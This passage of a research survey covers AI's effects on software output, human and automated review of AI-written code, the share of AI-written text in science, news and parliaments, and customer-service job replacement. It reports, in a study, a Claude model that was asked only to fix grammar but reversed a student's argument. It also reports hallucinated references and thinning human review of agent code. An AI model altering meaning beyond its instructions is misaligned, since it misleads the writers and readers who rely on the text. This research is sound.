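Autocomplete raised lines of code by 228%, so A starts at 3.28. The formula then gives a 54% increase in files, close to the observed 51%. Applying it again for each later stage gives a 9% increase in releases, compared with the observed 10%.

The formula also shows the effect of unlimited code. As A grows, 0.75/A³ approaches zero, and the factor for files approaches a limit of 1.59. For releases, the limit is only about 1.09. Once programmers have three times as much code, more of it hardly helps, because somebody still has to do the rest of the work. In economic terms, code and human effort are strong complements, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. An elasticity of zero would mean that the two had to be used in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes.

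The researchers call their model highly stylised, and a model with two adjustable values can fit five data points without accurately describing how people make software. Gains might also shrink for other reasons. AI tends to write longer code, which increases the number of lines without adding anything useful. A project that publishes a release every month may also put more into each release without publishing more of them.

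The results nevertheless suggest that people are still needed to decide what to build, check that changes are correct and work together, and judge when the product is ready. Demirer told Eastwood that some bottlenecks are technical tasks that people have to do because AI isn't good at them. Others are procedures from before AI, such as layers of approval, which companies could simplify or partly hand over to AI.

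The boundary between what AI tools do and what people do is moving. Autonomous agents increased pull requests more than commits because they open pull requests themselves, while autocomplete leaves that step to people. Interactive agents increased files, commits and pull requests by much more than the model predicts for a tool that only writes lines of code. The developers in the study adopted their tools by the end of 2025, and gains among early users of Claude Code rose sharply after Anthropic released a stronger model in November 2025. Human work may therefore limit the gains from newer agents less than the table implies.

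Demirer and colleagues also looked at app stores, where the number of new iPhone apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month before 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026. But total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in Apple's store, Google's store for Android phones or the store for Chrome browser extensions. The share of new iPhone apps that received fewer than ten ratings in that time rose from about 79% to 86%. The developers may have skipped the testing and polishing that make an app worth using, or people may not have found the apps among so many others. The data don't show which explanation is right, and they leave out software that companies write for their own use.

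## Whether people still review AI-written code

Before new code becomes part of a product, someone usually has to approve the pull request, whether a person or an agent opened it. The reviewer is normally a colleague at a company, or one of the maintainers who run an open-source project. They can approve the change, ask for corrections or reject it, and many projects block a change until somebody approves it. Code gets harder to remove after the merge because other work builds on it, so review is the last easy opportunity for a person to refuse what a machine has written. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026), a study of programmers' blogs and forum threads, calls review the control point that determines how a coding agent affects software.

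A recorded approval counts as a formal review, but the review is effective only if the reviewer had the time, knowledge and authority to reject the change. GitHub records who approved a change and what they wrote, but not whether they read it. One formal review reported in *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) was probably not effective. An AI agent summarised a bug fix, the human reviewer replied, "I cannot reproduce the bug, but the change looks very reasonable to me," and the project then merged the fix.

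Review comments are only a rough sign of attention, though most studies have to rely on them. A reviewer may read every line of a short fix and find nothing to say, while another may write "looks good" without opening the file.

### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company did not limit the use of its AI coding tools, and by the end of the study about 90% of pull requests carried the company's label for AI-written work.

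| | Before the target | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share that people approved without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Share with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |
| Share merged | 91% | 85% |

Output per developer reached 2.09 times the baseline, but AI may not have caused all of the increase. The researchers estimated a gain of about 1.5 times by comparing developers' output before and after they started using AI and adjusting for changes that affected everyone in the same month. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers don't seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces.

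Total volume rose 3.1-fold while the number of people reviewing rose only 1.5-fold, so the load per reviewer roughly doubled. Automated review overtook human review within months of the announcement. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment. Late in the period, the company also began letting AI formally approve some changes automatically.

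Careful human review did not get faster. Before volume surged, the slowest tenth of merged changes that received a written human comment took at least 63 hours from start to finish. That threshold peaked at 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026. The company kept up by giving a smaller share of its changes this kind of review.

The merge rate fell from 91% to 85%, so the share of pull requests that failed to merge rose from 9% to 15%, though He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat. Reviewers may have refused more changes, or authors may have abandoned more of their own. Reverts, which undo merged changes, made up a slightly smaller share of pull requests than before.

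Reviewers were at least as strict with AI-written code as with other code. Among pull requests by the same author in the same month, those labeled as AI-written were as likely as the others to get a human review, and they received about 9% more human comments after adjusting for size. Human review became less common for all code, probably because there was so much more code to review.

### Minutes per change

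Suppose a reviewer spends five hours a week reviewing and receives ten changes, so she has 30 minutes for each. If output doubles and her hours stay the same, she has 15 minutes for each of 20 changes. If the changes also grow from 35 lines to 61, as the median did at the company, her time per line falls from about 51 seconds to 15.

She could still give nine changes half an hour each and split the remaining half hour among the other eleven, at under three minutes each. Her record would then contain almost as many careful reviews as before, plus eleven quick approvals, much like the pattern He and colleagues found.

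Whether this is reckless depends on how well she chooses the nine. Some programmers in the study by Agarwal and colleagues recommend such a policy, with human approval for risky changes and automated checks for routine ones. But others warn that AI code often looks clean and professional even when it is wrong, which makes the risky changes harder to spot.

The five hours are also partly the company's choice. Programmers who write less code by hand have more time to review code, and with ten hours a week she could give all 20 changes their full half hour. Many programmers say they already spend more time reviewing than writing, and some find reviewing more tiring.

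### Agent-written changes in open source

Most agent-written pull requests in popular GitHub projects show no sign of human review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 of them and found no recorded review for 61%, reviews only by AI for 23%, and some visible human involvement for 16%.

These figures overstate how often agent-written code goes unreviewed. In projects that had pull requests from both agents and people, human involvement was visible in 30.1% of the agents' pull requests and 30.8% of the people's. The low overall figure therefore depends heavily on which projects are in the sample. Duma and colleagues also treat a pull request without comments as unreviewed, because they cannot tell whether anyone looked at it. At He and colleagues' company, people approved half of pull requests without commenting, and this rule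 would count those as having no human review.

In the projects where both agents and people opened pull requests, about 26% of human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI agent, such as telling it to fix a failing check, compared with 2% of those on people's pull requests. Someone who gives such an instruction is taking part, but may not have evaluated the code.

Agarwal and colleagues tracked only merged pull requests over time and found that the share of agents' pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% by early 2026, close to the rate for human-written ones. For 40.1% of agents' pull requests, though, the only reviewer was the developer who had assigned the agent the task. Agents' code gets more independent review than people's code if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, but less if she counts as the author. She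 may well know enough to judge the code, but she also has a reason to want the task finished.

Reviews may be getting lighter even as they become more common. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' pull requests over seven months. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments per review fell by 22% between reviewers' first tenth of reviews and their last. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

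Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely explanation, mainly because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also cut their comments most. But better code would produce the same pattern, since reviewers would approve more of it and find fewer problems to comment on. The approval rate tracked a reviewer's experience more closely than the calendar date, which is some evidence against this alternative, but the study didn't measure code quality and so cannot rule it out.

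### When AI joins the reviewers

Zhong and colleagues studied the arrival of AI reviewers in 1.02 million reviewed pull requests from 207 GitHub projects between May 2022 and February 2026. They compared each project's reviews before any generative AI took part, after language models began to comment, and after agents joined them.

Reviews became faster in most projects once agents took part. In projects that adopted AI reviewers gradually, review time fell from 8.5 to 6.0 days per thousand lines of code. In those that moved quickly to agents, it fell from 10.4 to 5.9. Projects that had relied heavily on the earlier language models saw no significant change. Reviews involving agents tended to cover larger changes, so part of the gain could come from dividing review time by the size of the change.

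The faster reviews were started by an agent or involved several agents. In 75% to 95% of them, agents did the inspection, and a person then typically added one short comment. A person still approved the code, but may have relied largely on the agent's summary.

Zhong and colleagues found that quality did not improve along with speed, but they measured quality by "review smells" rather than by counting bugs. These are warning signs in the process, such as very large changes or long delays. At least one appeared in 69% to 76% of human-only reviews and in 78% to 94% of those involving AI. Most of the difference came from "review buddies", where the same reviewer handles at least half of an author's pull requests. A project that has one AI tool review everything will show this sign automatically. Depending on one tool is risky because it may miss the same type of error every time, but the result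 doesn't show that more bugs got through.

### What the stable revert rate means

The company's record may show that automated review works. Output doubled and people commented on a much smaller share of changes, yet the share that had to be undone did not rise. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, provide direct evidence that AI can find bugs. They gave AI reviewers 1,000 past changes from open-source projects, each containing a bug that people had later confirmed, without telling the reviewers that the changes had bugs. The best reviewer identified 71.9% of the bugs within its top five comments, up from 47.7% for the best model five months earlier. It also caught 64.2% of the bugs that people had found only after the merge.

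But the AI reviewers' performance dropped by up to 25.5% on private company code. They had more trouble with large changes and with bugs that depend on distant parts of the program. Some accepted misleading descriptions of what a change did, which is a particular danger if another AI wrote the description. The main test measured how many known bugs they found, but not how many false alarms they raised.

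Alternatively, reverts may miss damage that takes a long time to appear. Suppose an online shop's developer asks an agent to add a discount, and the agent copies the existing tax calculation code instead of reusing it. Every test passes and an AI reviewer finds no error. A year later the tax rate changes, someone updates only one copy, and customers start to see two different prices. The developer who finds the problem will probably correct the second copy rather than revert the discount. A security flaw can also stay hidden until an attacker finds it.

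The company's own figures don't rule this out. He and colleagues estimate that among developers who adopted AI, bug fixes rose to 2.6 times their earlier number, while all pull requests rose to 1.8 times. The researchers couldn't tell whether the extra fixes dealt with old bugs or new ones. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature, but this check covered only 14 days and didn't count fixes made by other people. AI-written work also increased fastest after November 2025, so much of the code was less than six months old when the study ended. The data support the researchers' conclusion that quality didn't drop suddenly, but nothing stronger.

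Even if a team keeps its programming skills, it can lose its understanding of code that still works. People learn how a system fits together partly by reviewing colleagues' work. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) found that more than 95% of AI agents' comments suggested improvements or pointed out defects, while people also asked why the code worked as it did and explained things to each other. Projects adopted 56.5% of human reviewers' code suggestions but only 16.6% of the agents', and the agents' suggestions added more to the size and complexity of the code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam as saying, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore."

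### Evidence that could decide between them

A company could trace each serious bug or security incident back to the change that caused it, then record who or what reviewed that change and how long the fault stayed hidden. The company would need to follow the code for years. A simple comparison of human-reviewed and AI-reviewed changes could mislead, because companies may send their riskiest changes to people, which would make human review look worse than it is.

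The company could avoid that problem by picking, say, 200 changes at random from those that only AI had reviewed and giving experienced engineers plenty of time to examine them. If the engineers found hardly any serious faults, automated review would probably be working, but many serious faults would mean that the revert rate had stayed stable despite them. The company could also measure how long people take to modify AI-written code a year later, compared with similar human-written code, since poor design should slow that work.

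None of this directly tests whether anyone understands the code. To test this, Bodkin and colleagues propose that independent auditors choose a piece of work and ask the people responsible to explain its design and behaviour without AI help. A team that failed would have to stop developing that work until it could explain it. Bodkin and colleagues know of no published scheme for overseeing leading AI developers that requires such understanding for work to continue.

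## AI-written text in business, science and public communication

Writers almost never disclose in a press release or journal article that a language model helped to write it, whereas a software commit may name Claude Code as its co-author. Researchers therefore have to infer AI use from the wording, which they can do fairly well for a large collection of texts but much less well for a single text.

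### One text and a thousand texts

People are poor at judging whether a single text was written by AI. *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts* (Suvanto, McGlinchey et al., 2026) cites experiments in which readers told AI text from human text with 50% to 55% accuracy, close to chance. Detection software is more accurate, but its mistakes can damage a writer's reputation. In October 2026, days after the Caine Prize for African Writing was awarded, a journalist reported that a commercial detector had flagged nearly all of the winning story as AI-generated. The prize's organisers put the story under review, and the author denies using AI. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan et al., 2026) uses the case to warn against treating a detector's score as proof of who wrote a text.

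To estimate AI's share of a whole collection, nobody has to decide who wrote which text. Language models favour certain words, such as "delve" and "underscore", and these become more common as more texts involve AI. Let α be the share of texts written with AI. The share of all texts that contain a given word is then a weighted average:

observed = (1 − α) × human + α × AI

Here "human" is the share of human-written texts that contain the word, and "AI" is the share of AI-written texts that do. Subtracting the human rate from both sides leaves observed − human = α × (AI − human), so

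α = (observed − human) / (AI − human)

Suppose a word appears in 1% of human texts, 6% of AI texts and 2% of the texts under study. Then α = (2 − 1) / (6 − 1), or 20%.

In a collection of 1,000 texts, 200 would involve AI. The word would appear in 12 of those and in 8 of the 800 human texts. Anyone who treated the word as proof of AI use would wrongly accuse 8 writers and miss 188 of the 200 AI texts. The estimate of 20% would still be correct, because the formula accounts for both kinds of error.

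The estimate depends on how accurate the two rates are. Researchers can measure the human rate in texts from before ChatGPT, but they have to assume what it would be today. If fashion alone had raised it from 1% to 1.5%, α would be 11% instead of 20%. The AI rate is harder to estimate because it depends on the model and the prompt. If AI texts used the word 3% of the time instead of 6%, α would be 50%.

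### Three ways to get the rates

One approach is to count how often words appear in sample texts written by a language model. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The widespread adoption of large language model-assisted writing across society*, did this for many words and chose the AI share (α) that best fitted all of them. When they tested the method on mixtures with a known AI share of up to 25%, its error was always below 3.3%. But real writers may use different models and prompts than the researchers did. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, point out that two teams using this approach on the same computer science abstracts from early 2024 arrived at 35% and 18%.

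Excess-vocabulary methods don't require an estimate of the AI rate, the share of AI-assisted texts that contain a given word. Holzwarth and colleagues extended each word's trend from 2018 to 2022 and compared it with actual usage. On that trend, the word "these" should have appeared in 33% of biomedical abstracts in December 2025, but it appeared in 50%. The AI rate cannot exceed 100%, and using 100% in the formula gives the smallest possible value of α, the share of abstracts that involved AI. That value is 17/67, so at least 25% of the abstracts involved AI if the trend would otherwise have continued. To get closer to the true share, the researchers looked for abstracts that contained any word from a long list. Nearly every AI-assisted abstract should contain at least one, so the assumption of 100% is then almost right.

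Detectors, many of them commercial, classify each text separately. The share of texts they flag must be corrected for the human texts they flag by mistake and the AI texts they miss. For *The Behavioral Signature of GenAI in Scientific Communication*, Askitas (2025) trained a classifier on economics abstracts and versions of them that a model had rewritten. It was 97% accurate on test examples, but it flagged 13% of real abstracts from before ChatGPT. It flagged more than 32% of later ones, while Askitas estimates actual AI use at 16% to 19%.

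Edited text is the hardest for detectors to classify, since there may be no right answer to whether a person or a model wrote it. Visokay and colleagues tested several detectors on documents with a known proportion of AI text. The detectors missed some entirely AI-generated documents and flagged some mostly human-written ones, and they differed in which documents they got wrong.

### Complaints, press releases and job postings

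Liang and colleagues applied their method to four kinds of everyday institutional writing. Each share below is the proportion of sentences that a model generated or substantially changed, beyond fixing spelling and grammar.

| Texts | Number collected | Data end | Estimated AI share at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer finance complaints in the US | 687,241 | August 2024 | 17.7% |
| Company press releases | 537,413 | September 2024 | 16.5% to 23.8%, depending on the distributor |
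| United Nations press releases | 15,919 | September 2024 | 13.7% |
| LinkedIn job postings by small firms | 1,440,912 | October 2023 | 5% to 10%, depending on the type of job |

The figures for job postings are a year older than the rest, although the paper's abstract dates all four to late 2024. They also cover only firms that advertised at most two jobs a year. Among these, firms founded after 2015 used AI for 10% to 15% of the text in some types of posting, while those founded before 1980 were mostly below 5%. In the full set of 304 million postings, the share was 3% to 4%. Large firms post most of the vacancies, and they may reuse old adverts or have staff to write new ones.

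AI writing isn't confined to technical or highly educated people. The AI share of complaints was 19.9% in areas where fewer people than usual had a degree, compared with 17.4% elsewhere. Someone who struggles to write a formal letter to a bank has more to gain from a chatbot than someone who writes such letters for a living. The study did not measure whether AI-assisted complaints were more successful.

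### Whether AI writing levelled off

In all four kinds of text, AI use rose quickly in 2023 and then slowed or stopped. The share in complaints reached 15.3% by August 2023 and rose by little more than two percentage points over the next year. Liang and colleagues suggest that most people willing to use AI may already have been doing so, or that unreliable models and slow-moving organisations held others back. But they also say AI text may have become harder to recognise.

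A method calibrated on older AI text can show AI use levelling off when it is still rising. Suppose a word appears in 1% of human texts and 6% of AI texts, and 20% of all texts are AI-written. The word then appears in 2% of all texts. A year later the AI share has doubled to 40%, but newer models use the word less and some writers delete it, so its rate in AI texts has fallen to 3.5%. The word still appears in 2% of all texts (0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 3.5%), and a researcher who still assumed the 6% rate would conclude that AI use had stayed at 20%.

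Saad and Ting (2026) found in *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance* that AI-assisted papers used marker words 3.5 times as often as other papers in 2023, but only 1.5 times as often by 2026. Use of "delve" fell after mid-2024, once it was widely known as a sign of AI, while use of "underscore" kept rising. After adjusting for the narrowing gap, Saad and Ting estimated that the share of papers written with AI assistance rose from 20% in 2024 to 54% in 2025 and 87% in the first half of 2026.

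Evidence from the web is less conclusive. Visokay and colleagues estimate that 24% of web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. The share had grown by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to early 2025 and by 8.1 points a year since then. But they also cite Graphite figures showing that AI's share of newly published English-language articles stayed roughly level from early 2025 to early 2026.

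Both findings can be true, because one concerns all existing pages and the other only new ones. If a website with 100 human-written pages adds 20 pages a year, half of them written by AI, AI's share of new pages stays at 50%, but its share of the whole site rises to 8% after one year, 14% after two and 19% after three. AI's share of all web pages could also grow faster after its share of new pages stopped rising than it did in 2023, when its share of new pages was much lower.

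AI's share of new web articles may therefore have stopped growing for a time. Scientific writing gives better reason to doubt that AI writing in general reached its limit in 2024. Liang and colleagues' data end in 2024 or earlier, so they can't show whether AI use in complaints and press releases followed the same course.

### Scientific papers and peer reviews

Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025) introduced the excess-vocabulary method in a study of 15 million biomedical abstracts. They concluded that AI had helped to write at least 13.5% of those published in 2024, according to the summary in *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026). They based this minimum on the gap between observed and expected word use. Holzwarth and colleagues, including Kobak, improved the method and estimated the 2024 figure at 31% in a related collection of abstracts.

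By December 2025, an estimated 68% of abstracts and 89% of full papers showed signs of AI assistance. The estimate draws on nearly 1.2 million open-access papers published since 2017. A full paper counts if AI helped with any part of it, which explains much of the difference.

The 89% estimate for biomedical papers is less reliable than the 68%. Saad and Ting tried the same method on the full text of astronomy papers, using words such as "galaxy" and "redshift" that AI use should not make more common. The method should have found no AI use, but it estimated that AI had helped with 51% of the papers. Astronomy papers have been getting longer, and a longer paper is more likely to contain any given word at least once. Holzwarth and colleagues' results for excerpts of equal length don't have this weakness. In December 2025, they found signs of AI in 68% of 255-word excerpts from papers' discussion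 sections and 32% of those from methods sections. It is therefore safer to say that AI helped with at least two-thirds of biomedical papers than that it helped with about nine-tenths.

Saad and Ting's own figures rest on a different assumption, that authors who used a model without disclosing it used marker words at the same rate as those who disclosed it. Their sample of AI-assisted astronomy writing was 392 papers whose authors had disclosed using a model. If those authors had used twice as many marker words as the authors who didn't disclose, the estimate for 2025 would rise by 22 percentage points. The estimate never fell below 36% in any variation they tried.

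In 2025 an estimated 85% of biomedical papers from South Korea had AI assistance, compared with 82% from China and 28% from the UK. Much of this assistance is probably help with English. Papers from countries where most people don't speak English as a first language used to contain fewer of the marker words, many of which are uncommon, but had almost caught up by 2025. As a result, good prose has become a weaker sign of good research. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) found in three large collections of preprints that AI use made scientists more productive and complex language a less reliable guide to quality.

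Hardly any authors disclose their use of AI. In 2025, only 0.81% of astronomy papers did, or about one for every 66 papers that showed signs of AI use.

AI also writes some of the reviews that help decide which papers get published. The first estimates came from computer science conferences held soon after ChatGPT's release. At EMNLP 2023, a language processing conference, models had substantially modified an estimated 16.9% of the sentences in reviews. For the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a machine learning conference, the commercial detector Pangram classified 21% of about 75,000 reviews as AI-generated. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) note that the conference prohibited such reviews and that senior colleagues could see who had written each one. The two percentages don't show a trend because the first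 counts sentences and the second counts whole reviews.

### Newspapers, web pages and parliaments

About 9% of American newspaper articles in the summer of 2025 were partly or fully AI-generated, according to Russell and colleagues (2025) in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*. They ran the AI-text detector Pangram on 186,000 articles from 1,500 newspapers' websites and found AI text most often in small local papers and in articles on topics such as weather and technology. At the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal*, opinion pieces were 6.4 times as likely as news articles to contain AI text. Many of the opinion pieces with AI text were by prominent public figures. The researchers also read 200 flagged articles and found no disclosure of AI use in 96.5% of them.

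Visokay and colleagues' study of the web covers 5.1 million pages from 2019 to August 2026. They corrected the results for the detectors' errors, partly by measuring how often the detectors flagged pages from before 2022. AI text was most common on sites that few important sites link to, such as those of small businesses and local clubs, where it appeared on 27.5% of pages, compared with 11.6% on the most prominent sites. It appeared on 29.5% of pages at commercial .com addresses, but only about 6% of those on American government and university sites ending in .gov and .edu. It was nearly twice as common on pages only in English as on pages in other languages. Because so much of the growth came from little-known sites, a reader who mostly visits major ones will meet less AI text than the overall share of 24%.

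The best data on AI-written text in parliaments come from documents. Suvanto and colleagues examined written statements to the UK Parliament and motions by members of Sweden's parliament, leaving out spoken contributions because transcripts contain traces of spontaneous speech. Their classifier labelled 2.1% of whole UK statements from the first four months of 2026 as AI-generated, up from about 0.1% in 2021. In Sweden, the share rose from almost nothing to 6.5% of motions in the 2025–26 session.

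More documents contained at least one paragraph that looked AI-generated. In the UK the share was 15.5% in 2026, but the classifier had also flagged 2.4% of statements in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. If the classifier wrongly flags 2.4% of human-written statements and detects every AI paragraph, the formula gives an estimate of about 13%. None of the British or Swedish texts disclosed any use of AI. *The Independent* reported in September 2025 that Labour members of parliament had been accused of using AI to write their speeches, but there is no comparable estimate for speeches.

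### Polishing, drafting and full authorship

A press officer might write a release herself and have a model polish it, give the model her notes and rework its draft, or type a one-line request and publish the result. Estimates of AI-written text are not a reliable guide to which she did, because they measure how much of the model's wording survives. If she accepts every change the model suggests, a release she wrote herself may look more like AI writing than a model draft she reworked.

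The studies also differ in what they count as AI use. Saad and Ting count a paper even if a model only corrected the grammar in one section, and nearly all the authors who disclosed AI use said it was for language editing. Their 87% is therefore the share of papers in which a model wrote or edited any of the prose, and it gives almost no information about who did the astronomy. Visokay and colleagues count generated and edited pages together. Liang and colleagues exclude simple corrections but count both summaries of existing material and prose that a model wrote from an outline.

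Suvanto and colleagues come closest to measuring full authorship. They trained their classifier on texts that a model had written from a short summary, and they report results for both whole documents and single paragraphs. In the UK in 2026, about seven times as many statements had at least one flagged paragraph as were flagged in full. This suggests that partial use is much more common than full authorship, though the classifier is also more likely to misjudge a single paragraph.

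Even when a model writes a whole text, the person has delegated the work only if they let the text stand with little checking. Word counts don't measure checking, but some errors are evidence that little was done. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked in four collections of research papers for references to works that don't exist, and estimated that the collections would contain 146,932 such references for 2025 alone. An author who had tried to look up any of these works would have found nothing. The false references were spread thinly over many otherwise normal papers, so a few fraudsters can't account for them. In newspapers, Russell and colleagues found invented claims 8.2 times as often in articles flagged as AI-generated as in those classified as human.

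These errors give only a minimum estimate of how much text was published unchecked, because a press officer who publishes an accurate release without reading it leaves no such evidence. Nor do they show that a whole text went unchecked, since an author may have checked every argument but trusted the model with the bibliography.

### Whether the meaning changes

Asking a model to polish a text can change its meaning as well as its style. In *How LLMs Distort & Transform Our Language*, presented at ICLR 2026, Abdulhai and colleagues reported a randomised study of 50 people who wrote essays with or without a language model. The essays written with the model differed in style and content from those written without it, and the people who used it said their essays were less creative and less in their own voice.

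The full paper extends the study to 100 people, who wrote essays on the question "Does money lead to happiness?" The researchers gave 55 of them access to GPT-4o mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, and let them use it as they liked. About half of the 55 wrote most of their essay themselves, some without using the model at all. The rest relied on it heavily, and their essays were 69% more likely to take a neutral position than those of people without access. The heavy users were as satisfied with their essays as the people who had written alone.

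Access to the model was randomised, but participants chose whether to rely on it, which makes the comparison weaker evidence. Someone with no strong opinion about money and happiness may be more willing to let a model write the essay, and would probably have written a neutral one anyway. The participants were also paid online volunteers, with little reason to care what they argued in their essays.

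A second experiment avoids this problem by comparing how people and models revise the same essays. Abdulhai and colleagues took 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021, along with an expert's comments on each and the student's own revision. They had three models revise the original drafts. The models made larger changes than the students did, and moved the essays in the same direction, while the students' changes went in various directions. This result is also relevant to whether AI narrows the range of ideas in a population.

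The meaning sometimes changed even when the researchers asked only for grammatical corrections. One student wrote that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars because their benefits did not outweigh their drawbacks. A version of Anthropic's Claude turned this doubt about the cars into a doubt about timing by writing that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, and that America was not ready until it could introduce the cars efficiently.

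It is less clear how often this happens. The researchers measured changes in meaning mainly by having software convert each essay into a list of numbers and comparing the lists, but this measure can also respond to changes in style. For example, the models removed many pronouns and added adjectives, which may alter the numbers without altering the argument. The models were also small and cheap, and stronger ones may more faithfully follow an instruction to correct only the grammar. Above all, no student saw the edits, so the experiment shows only what models propose. A careful writer would have rejected the change about drawbacks and benefits.

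Abdulhai and colleagues compared about 9,000 pairs of reviews that people had submitted to ICLR under their own names. Each pair had one human and one AI-generated review of the same paper. Human reviewers were 58% more likely to criticise a paper's clarity, while the AI-generated reviews were more than twice as likely to comment on whether others could reproduce the results. The AI-generated reviews also gave slightly higher scores, averaging 4.43 compared with 4.13. The study's abstract describes this 0.3-point difference as a full point.

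Both reviews in a pair concern the same paper, so the gap can't be explained by differences in quality between papers, but it could be explained by differences between reviewers. Those who broke the rules by having a model write their review may already have been less careful or more generous, and nobody knows what they would have written themselves.

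## Customer service and the replacement of staff by AI

Customer service also consists largely of writing, but here companies can measure the results because they record how long each conversation takes and whether the customer comes back. Companies use language models either to suggest replies to staff, who keep their jobs and decide what to send, or to answer customers directly. The second use can lead to replacement, which means that a company removes a job or leaves it unfilled because a model does the work.

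### Suggestions for support staff

The best-known evidence on assistance comes from Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025). *Generative AI at Work* studied 5,172 people who gave technical support to business customers. Their employer introduced an AI assistant in stages, so the researchers could compare the change in output among staff who had it with the change among colleagues who were still waiting. A quiet season or an improved product would affect both groups, so it should not distort the comparison.

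With the assistant, staff resolved 15% more issues per hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled staff worked faster and better. The most experienced and most skilled became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly. In the 2023 version of the study, by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, the average gain was 14% and the gain for novices and less skilled workers was 34%. After ten months, staff with the assistant were resolving about 3.2 issues an hour, compared with about 2.6 for those who never had it, according to *The Economics of Generative AI*, a summary by the US National Bureau of Economic Research.

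The assistant may have passed on the habits of the best staff to their colleagues, which would explain why the best staff had little to gain. It may even have hindered them. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in customer service at the Chinese company Alibaba, found signs that AI can disrupt how top performers work.

AI assistance can reduce the number of jobs even if a person still answers every customer. If 100 people each become 15% more productive and the number of customers stays the same, 87 people can do the work. The employer could instead use the gain to shorten queues or offer more help. Output per hour doesn't show which the employer chose.

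The larger gain for novices ought to make inexperienced people more attractive to hire, provided that people still handle the simple questions. If a chatbot handles password resets and questions about delivery dates, novices lose the work they would have started on.

### Klarna

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, introduced a customer service chatbot built with OpenAI in early 2024. It handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, about two-thirds of all chats, according to Sacra's *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support*. Klarna said the chatbot was doing the work of 700 full-time staff. Fortune (2024) reported that conversations took 2 minutes on average instead of 11, and that repeat inquiries had fallen by 25%.

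The figure of 700 depends heavily on assumptions. At 11 minutes each, 2.3 million conversations would take about 420,000 hours. If a full-time employee works 160 hours a month, that is the work of more than 2,600 people handling one chat at a time. To arrive at 700, Klarna must have assumed that each person handles almost four chats at once, or that the chatbot's conversations were much easier than average. If they were easier, the drop from 11 minutes to 2 is partly due to the easier questions.

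In August 2024 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said he hoped to shrink the company to about 2,000 employees, from a peak of 5,000. The number had already fallen to 3,800 in a year because Klarna did not replace people who left, according to Finextra. Fortune (2024) noted that Klarna outsourced its customer service. Its customer service chatbot therefore can't be the only reason Klarna's own workforce shrank. Other uses of AI, or an ordinary decision to hire less, may have contributed.

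In May 2025 Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that customers would always be able to reach a person, and that Klarna was recruiting people for this. It was testing what he called "an Uber-type of setup", in which people log in and work remotely. According to PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service*, he hoped these remote workers would eventually replace the few thousand people who worked for Klarna's contractors. The contractors' staff were still answering customers more than a year after the chatbot had taken over most chats.

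Klarna reversed its position on whether customers need access to a person, but it did not take work back from the chatbot, so the many reports that treated this as a retreat from AI were only partly right. Klarna still expected its workforce to shrink through attrition, according to Maginative's *Klarna Dials Back its AI Customer Service Strategy*. By early 2026, the company said the chatbot was doing the work of more than 850 full-time staff. The new human jobs were on more flexible terms than the old ones.

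### Salesforce and Commonwealth Bank of Australia

Marc Benioff, chief executive of the American business software company Salesforce, said in a 2025 podcast interview that the company had cut its support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000 with the help of its own AI agents. Salesforce then explained that it had stopped filling vacancies for support engineers and had moved hundreds of people into other departments, such as sales. It did not say how many of the roughly 4,000 support jobs were cut through layoffs. Unfilled vacancies still count as replacement if AI now does the work. Salesforce also sells these agents to other companies, so it has a reason to emphasise how many people they can replace.

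In July 2025 Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs because a new AI voice bot had reduced calls by about 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union said that calls were increasing, and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer the phones. The union took the dispute to Australia's workplace tribunal. In August the bank apologised, admitted that the jobs were not redundant and let the 45 people keep them.

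The number of jobs was very small for such a large bank, but the case is unusual because somebody with inside knowledge challenged the bank's account of what AI had achieved. If the union was right about the calls, the bank had counted the calls the bot answered without checking whether its staff had less work.

### What "resolved without a human" leaves out

Companies that sell or use customer service bots often report the share of conversations "resolved without a human". This usually means that the conversation ended without a transfer to staff, whether or not the customer got what they needed.

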